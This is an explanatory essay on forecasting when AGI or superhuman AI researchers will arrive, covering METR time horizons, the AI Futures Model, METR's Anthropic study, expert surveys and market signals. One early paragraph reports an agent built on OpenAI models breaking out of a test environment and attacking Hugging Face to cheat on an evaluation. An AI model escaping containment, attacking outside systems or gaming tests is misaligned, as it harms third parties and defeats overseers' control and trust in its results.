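People would also fail this standard if neuroscientists one day explained human behavior completely in terms of neurons. Nor can anyone work out which theorems a model can prove just from knowing that it predicts text. Leon Bergen, one of the four professors, says that they and their colleagues have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci and Bergen could agree on everything a model will do next year and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent, so no test of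 its abilities would settle their argument.

Claims about later stages have the same problem. In July 2026 an agent using two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman said that month, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and that Elon Musk wrote much the same. Brian Jackson, an analyst, disagreed because the agent was pursuing a task people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. None of them disputed what the agent had done. Altman expects the change to be gradual and to begin while daily life still seems normal, so on his view almost any advance can count as a sign that it has begun.

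### Milestones that leave little room for opinion

A claim leaves the least room for opinion when something other than a person's judgment settles it. Lean accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and people who disagree about whether AI can think agree on that date. The bending of starlight would play a similar role in Hassabis's test. Fixed exams such as those in the Metaculus question come next, although people still have to grade the Turing test. A vote by experts leaves the most room for opinion, even when the experts have a written standard.

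The clearest milestones are narrow, so none can show by itself that machines outthink people in general. Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking several abilities separately instead of waiting for one threshold. If a forecaster gives separate dates for proving theorems, diagnosing patients and repairing plumbing, readers can tell which dates were right and which were wrong.

Definitions matter most while machines are ahead of people in some fields and behind in others. In the five-field example, everyone agrees before 2025 that AGI has not arrived and after 2048 that it has, whichever definition they use. The claim that its arrival will be obvious to everyone is true by the end of this period. In 2026 machines prove famous conjectures but miscount coffee mugs, so the date of AGI still depends on who is judging and which abilities they count.

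## What trends and models say about the date

A forecaster can avoid the dispute over who decides that AGI has arrived by choosing a measurable quantity, plotting its growth, and working out when it will reach a certain level. She still has to choose the level, and that choice can affect the predicted date more than the trend does.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, made an influential early forecast based on computing power. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using "biological anchors" for comparison. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in a person's first 30 years. Cotra put the total for all of evolution at about 10⁴¹. She weighted these and several anchors in between, and estimated when someone could afford each amount of computation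 as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The highest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on weights that nobody could check. Forecasters now rely more on measurements of what AI models can do.

### Measuring AI by how long people take

The most widely used of these measurements is time horizon, which the Berkeley nonprofit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR gave people with relevant expertise a set of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. It then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer:

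P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply the curve falls, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which its chance of success is one-half. If *h* is four hours and β is 0.6, the model completes about 65% of two-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which the curve falls to 80%, is only about 48 minutes.

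The hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long the model can work alone. The model may finish the task in ten minutes.

Whitfill and colleagues relied on a seven-month doubling time, or 3.3-fold growth a year. METR later added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the trend since 2024 turned out to be much faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts it at tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months.

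Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated the faster pace. In January 2026, when the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

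The date depends heavily on which trend is used. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach that horizon in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months, or in the spring of 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### Weaknesses of the measure

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 3.6 doublings above the lower end, so even at the faster pace, the uncertainty about this one model covered more than a year of progress. Cotra explains that the interval was wide because the model could do nearly everything in the task set, which had few very long tasks, and because METR had often estimated how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

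A tenfold increase in task length may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models passed through the easier range, look more impressive than it was. It does not account for the later growth, which took place where difficulty rises almost as METR had assumed.

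The tasks are also mostly ones that a computer can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the graph measures software engineering, yet people share it as a sign that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the second half of their title warns that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

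That result matters for the date because part of research is deciding what is worth trying. A model that can complete very long, well-specified programming tasks might still need a person to specify them.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built a model of what happens when AI starts to speed up AI research. The *AI Futures Model* works in a loop:

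1. The inputs are the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers, and how capable AI is today, which the model expresses as effective compute.
2. The capability of AI determines how much of the coding it can do. Human and AI coders together supply a certain amount of coding labor.
3. Coding labor and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run. Extra coders help less and less if the chips are busy.
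4. *Research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them, determines how much the company learns from each one. The authors estimate that the best human researchers get about four times as much from their experiments as the median researcher. AI improves at this too.
5. What the company learns makes its algorithms more efficient, although each discovery is harder than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute, and the calculation returns to step 2.

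Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns that Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about. Suppose each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take twice as much research, but also lets AI researchers do 2.5 times as much research a month. Each doubling then takes 80% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, any number of doublings would take less than 30 months in total (6 ÷ 0.2), unless some limit outside the calculation stops them. If each doubling lets the researchers do only 1.6 times as much, the next takes 25% longer, and progress slows.

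The model gives dates for several milestones. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The last milestone is superintelligence.

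The model takes as an input how far away the automated coder is. The AI Futures Project first estimated this from time horizon, but acknowledged in its August 2026 update that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, a 12-hour horizon grows to a work-year in about 19 months and becomes infinite in 36.

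The forecast therefore includes a second method, based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates uplift minus one. In August, Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder required an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

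The weak point is the estimate of present uplift. Anthropic's employees put their own at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. In METR's controlled trials, where developers do some tasks with AI and some without, early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down, while newer ones gave an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. But METR (2026) now considers this method unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back some of their tasks, which probably made the measured uplift too low.

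A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have biased their choices.

### Changes from April 2025 to November 2026

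Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people, in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they wrote it because they knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through. The title misled many readers about the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had already moved to 2028. The median can be later than the most likely year because a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

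| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: 2028 | Superhuman coder: 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 | New evidence |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier; superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | Slightly earlier | Both, with small effects |
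| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | New evidence |

The rows use different milestones, so only some are directly comparable. A superhuman coder is similar to an automated coder but somewhat more capable.

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. The date moved because the new model used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. AI progress itself had not slowed by that much. Several newspapers then compared the old model's most likely year with the new model's median, which made the change look larger than it was, according to a clarification summarized by Longterm Wiki.

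By April 2026 the forecast dates had moved more than a year earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mostly to METR's revised measurements and to new models that stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a change based more on his judgment of the evidence than on measurement.

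The August revision changed the forecasting model more than the dates. It took into account that a company has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Some of the forecasters had been allowing for government action and others had not, so they agreed to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates after August are therefore earlier than they would be if they allowed for a pause.

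### METR's study of Anthropic

The November revision came mostly from a single study. On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that an outside group's access was valuable because most such information has come from AI companies themselves.

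METR measured AI progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all its evidence, METR thought progress on well-specified tasks had sped up about twofold, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

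Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent speed-up comes from a starting point that was too low.

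Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could explain the data with one large jump at the model called Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule that out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well. A jump may happen only once, so forecasts depend on whether growth has also sped up. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress. Epoch AI deals with this in its own analyses by drawing straight lines between successive record-setting models.

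METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could not discuss. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted that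 analysis too. The 1.9 deserves more weight than the 80% because outsiders have at least been able to refit the index scores.

### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues in three steps that if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. She works at METR but had no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence.

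First, progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it. Second, researchers need experiments as well as ideas. If the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to

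√(labor × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Third, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labor has to keep growing. She estimates a speed-up of about ten times for the researchers, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff reported about 12 times in informal polls.

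A tenfold speed-up means that each researcher works as if living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because teams waste effort on coordination. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt called this "serial labor acceleration". He thought even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at the time, and wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it.

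Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the spring of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but he calculated that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

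On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned METR's findings into dates. They estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is about what one gets by assigning 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
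|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They call for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe.

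The first method requires no further acceleration. If AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, it reaches the required level by the end of 2027. The forecast would therefore still hold if the feedback loop turned out somewhat weaker than expected, as long as the estimate of the recent rate is accurate and research taste is what matters.

The last method deserves less trust. Three months earlier, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of the model. Filtering keeps only these unusual runs and assumes they are right about what happens next. If METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong in some other way, the filter selects the wrong runs. The authors investigated why their model had failed but could not reach a strong conclusion.

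### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely confirmed it, but later changed his mind. He gives several reasons in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

His first objection is that automating AI research is not the same as building superintelligence. METR studied the field where AI companies have the most data and expertise and can quickly test whether something works. An AI that is superhuman at improving algorithms might still need years of data from hospitals, courts and factories to outdo the experts there. The AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as more AI research, but METR's report contains no evidence about that step.

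This objection doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. It does weaken the forecast of a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, because that forecast depends on both steps happening within about a year. In its latest tests, METR found problems with judgment that make the second step look harder, although they are also a problem for the first.

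Tadepalli also thinks computing power may explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company also uses computing power for experiments. Greenblatt has a model in which progress in software is proportional to

labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

Doubling the computing power for experiments multiplies this by 1.37, which, by Greenblatt's figures, makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without help from AI. Anthropic also had a good reason to buy more chips. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so each extra chip is worth more.

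Under Cotra's simpler formula, if algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before with no extra chips, labor must have risen by a factor of 6.25, because √6.25 = 2.5. If experimental compute has also risen to 2.5 times its usual level, labor need only have risen by a factor of 2.5, and each accounts for half of the gain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues along these lines that AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50%.

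The forecast depends on a loop in which better AI produces better AI. Even if AI caused the extra spending on chips by making it worthwhile, a company with better software still needs investors to pay for more chips. The more the speed-up depends on chips, the harder it will be to sustain.

His third argument is that the reported speed-ups are too large to believe. The 12 came from polls on the messaging service Slack, in which employees chose an emoji to show how much faster the latest model made them, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that with even a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would, under his assumptions, rather lose 91% of its experimental compute, or 98% of its researchers, than go without advanced AI. The first figure follows from Greenblatt's formula, since 7^0.55 ≈ 2.9 and losing 91% of the compute cancels that out (0.09^0.45 ≈ 1/2.9). The second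 follows if making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many of them.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

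Asking people what they would give up is better than asking them to name a multiple, because it makes them think about what they would lose. The answers still probably understate the total effect, because they leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. They also come from a different company, but a factor of 1.3 at one leading company is still hard to reconcile with a factor of 10 at another.

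Tadepalli's fourth reason is Google DeepMind's recent progress. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it among the leading developers because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to pull further ahead. DeepMind's newest Gemini models have since done very well on benchmarks. If a company can catch up while using weaker models for its research, the quality of those models does not yet determine which company leads. He concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

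Finally, he calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric", because many sharply shortened their timelines based on a single report. His arguments give reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the speedup in AI research and that the speedup will continue to compound, but they don't show that research hasn't sped up.

### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improvements in AI methods, products that use those methods, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the large effects of AI to take decades because that spread depends on how fast people, companies and laws change.

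Their model is the spread of electricity in factories. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Driverless cars have been similarly slow to spread. Five of them completed a 132-mile desert course in 2005, but the public could not hail one without a safety driver until 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

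Caution slows adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system has to test it, train its staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for errors. Better models do not make these steps much faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think slow adoption holds back the technology itself. Much of what an experienced nurse or manager knows is not written down, so AI can learn it only by working in real organizations. Each improvement can therefore come only after the last one has spread. This supports Tadepalli's first objection, because it gives a reason why an AI that excels at AI research might take a long time to become as good at other work. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

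Their argument works less well against the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. Anthropic builds the model, employs the researchers who use it and owns the code they work on, so it can adopt a new model within days, before the slower steps that involve regulators or outside customers.

If a superhuman AI researcher quickly led to AI that outperformed top experts in every field, machines would outthink humans well before most companies had learned to use them. Slow adoption would then delay the effects on jobs and growth without changing the date when machines outthink humans.

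### What could settle the matter in 2027

Under the AI Futures Project's definition, what a company would give up to keep its newest models should show whether they include a superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI could repeat its survey, and Anthropic could ask its staff the same question. If researchers soon said they would trade away 90% of their colleagues or their computing power to keep the newest models, Tadepalli's third objection would fail. If the answers stayed near 30% or 40%, the predicted date would have to be later, however high the models scored on benchmarks.

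Anthropic's index is a test of whether the loop is compounding. By dprkay's reading, it has recently risen about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15 before October 2025. Growth well above 29 would support the AI Futures Project's view, especially if experimental compute had not grown unusually fast. A fall back toward 15 would suggest that a one-time jump had raised the 2026 figures. Steady growth at 29 would be harder to interpret, because even at that rate the simplest extrapolation reaches a superhuman AI researcher by the end of the year.

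A shortage of money or chips would be the best test of the two explanations. If a company's experimental compute returned to its usual growth rate but its progress stayed at twice the old pace, AI labor would be the likely cause. If progress slowed too, Tadepalli would be right that the extra compute had driven it. Outsiders can make this comparison only if companies publish how much computing power they use for experiments, or let a group like METR publish it.

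METR can also repeat its test of judgment, in which models design evaluations. If METR's staff wanted to use a model's designs, the model would have done real research that no program can grade. Another year without a useful design would count against the forecast, even if time horizons on programming tasks reached months.

Testing the second step, from AI research to everything else, requires evidence from other fields. If models that speed up AI research also start to outdo senior lawyers, managers and biologists within months, without years of new data from those fields, the AI Futures Project will have been right to treat the step as a continuation of the same progress. If they pull ahead in programming and mathematics while their judgment in other fields improves slowly, that would favor Tadepalli, Narayanan and Kapoor. Employment and productivity figures will provide little evidence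 in 2027, since both sides could explain a year without large effects.

The filtered model gives the earliest forecast, with a median of February 2027, so it will be tested first. It will look poor if no company is close to a superhuman AI researcher by the summer of 2027, but the other methods allow until December or even mid-2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in September 2026. If companies or governments agreed to one, none of these forecasts would get a fair test, because the slowdown could explain why a superhuman AI researcher had not arrived on time.

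## What experts and forecasters expect, and how their forecasts have scored

Most AI researchers have given much later dates than the AI Futures Project. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

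Only 15% took part, so the results could be skewed if people who expect AI soon are keener to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers tried to prevent this by describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying respondents. They also compared people who replied with people who didn't. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

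| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The date for full automation of labor also moved, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the combined forecast moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, with an average change of one year. If researchers thought AI had come 13 years closer to doing everything, one would expect their dates for particular tasks to have changed more. They may have revised their general impression of AI more than their view of what each task requires.

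In 2026, AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an older survey that gave even odds of HLMI between about 2040 and 2050, earlier than the survey conducted in 2016. But the older survey defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

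### How wording and arithmetic change the date

In the 2023 survey, half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. The two questions should produce the same forecast, but the first produced earlier dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. The median respondent who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the median respondent in the other group gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

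They combined the answers by fitting a curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves' probabilities for each calendar year. The type of curve they chose can match any two points but not always all three. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

Among those who named a year for even odds of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years. The mean was 1,310 years, which is useless as a summary because a few people gave enormous numbers.

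The choice between mean and median matters for probabilities too. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. For 2060 they say 10%, 70% and 99%, so the mean is about 60% and the median is 70%. Compared with the median, the mean makes HLMI look more likely by the early date and less likely by the later one. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked.

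He prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also combines the answers about tasks and occupations, since both describe machines that can do all human work. With these changes, the same survey gives a 50% chance by 2073, instead of by 2047 or 2116. He recommends reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Respondents disagreed more than this range shows. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

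The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the result "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". For example, the combined forecasts put HLMI 24 years away and the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem 27 years away, even though HLMI includes every task and so cannot arrive before machines can solve such a problem. The example in the question was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

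### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, includes economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as computer scientists, and the institute asks superforecasters the same questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The median year if it comes was 2047 for the superforecasters and 2050 for the experts. The experts' figures imply an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

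The institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be a "technology of the century", like electricity. They gave another 35% to the two levels above that, which are comparable to agriculture and the rise of humans. This is well above 20%, which suggests that many of the experts think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

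Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The superforecasters also expected faster progress on METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete. The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with an 80% success rate was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

These dates already look late. In May 2026, before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings. AI would reach that level in early 2027 at METR's older pace of one doubling every seven months, or about five months after that estimate at the faster recent pace.

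Forecasts also vary with where people work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. They predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of LEAP's first results. The difference may reflect inside knowledge, financial interest and self-selection, since people who doubt that AGI is near may be less likely to join a company trying to build it.

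### Individual forecasts and prediction markets

On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", his term for AI with typical human abilities, before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg. His view has changed little since a 2011 interview, in which he said human-level AI was as likely as not by 2028. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October. His date is similar to Legg's, but he is forecasting a more capable system, because his definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

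The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich did not define AGI, so it is unclear what would count as a miss. Benaich grades his own predictions every year, which few forecasters do. Of his previous ten, he judged two right, five partly right and three wrong.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more cautious. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), he argued that current models do not learn from experience on the job. A new employee improves over months as mistakes are corrected, while a model mostly starts afresh each time. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He wrote this before the AI results of 2026.

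Opinions can change greatly in a few months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin himself had just prepared a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer.

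Forecasting websites combine many people's predictions and update the result continuously. On Metaculus, where people compete to be accurate instead of betting money, the median date for the four-part AGI question was about 50 years away in 2020. By the end of 2024, it was 2031.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 40 cents, traders as a group are treating the chance as about 40%. Prices are a less reliable guide to the chances of distant events. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2040 costs 80 cents and a well-informed trader thinks the chance is 90%. She expects to make 12.5% by buying it, but may have to wait up to 14 years. If AGI arrives near the end of that period, her expected return is less than 1% a year, so she would do better with a savings account. The price can therefore stay at 80 cents even if she is right.

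### What interest rates may reveal

Bond markets are much larger, and some economists think they contain a forecast of AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which they first published in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should make them save less or borrow more, which raises the *real interest rate*, the rate after inflation. In a simple version of the standard economic model,

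real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + yearly growth in consumption.

If impatience adds 1% and people expect consumption to grow 2% a year with no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect AI to raise that growth to 30%, the rate is 31%. In early 2023, investors could lend to the US government for 30 years at a real rate of about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets were not expecting transformative AI within those 30 years, whether it turned out well or badly.

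This would be strong evidence against a belief that AI is almost certain to transform the economy soon, but it is much weaker evidence against a belief that AI has a substantial chance of doing so. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that growth jumps to 30% in ten years and a 50% chance that it stays at 2%. A dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays at 2% and almost nothing if it jumps, because people would be so rich that an extra dollar would hardly matter. On average it is worth about 20 cents, which corresponds to an annual interest rate of 5.3%. With a 10% chance of the jump, the rate is only about 3.4%.

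A rise from 3% to 3.4% would be impossible to distinguish from the effects of other influences, such as government borrowing, an aging population or changes in central bank policy. The real rate on those bonds had risen to about 2.5% by 2025, but the rise has several explanations that do not involve AI. The argument also assumes that people who expect transformative AI want to save less. But someone who expects to lose her job to a machine may save more, which pushes rates down.

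Investors can also be wrong. If a few of them foresee AGI, they can bet on higher interest rates by selling long-term bonds, but they profit only once other investors agree, which might take many years.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

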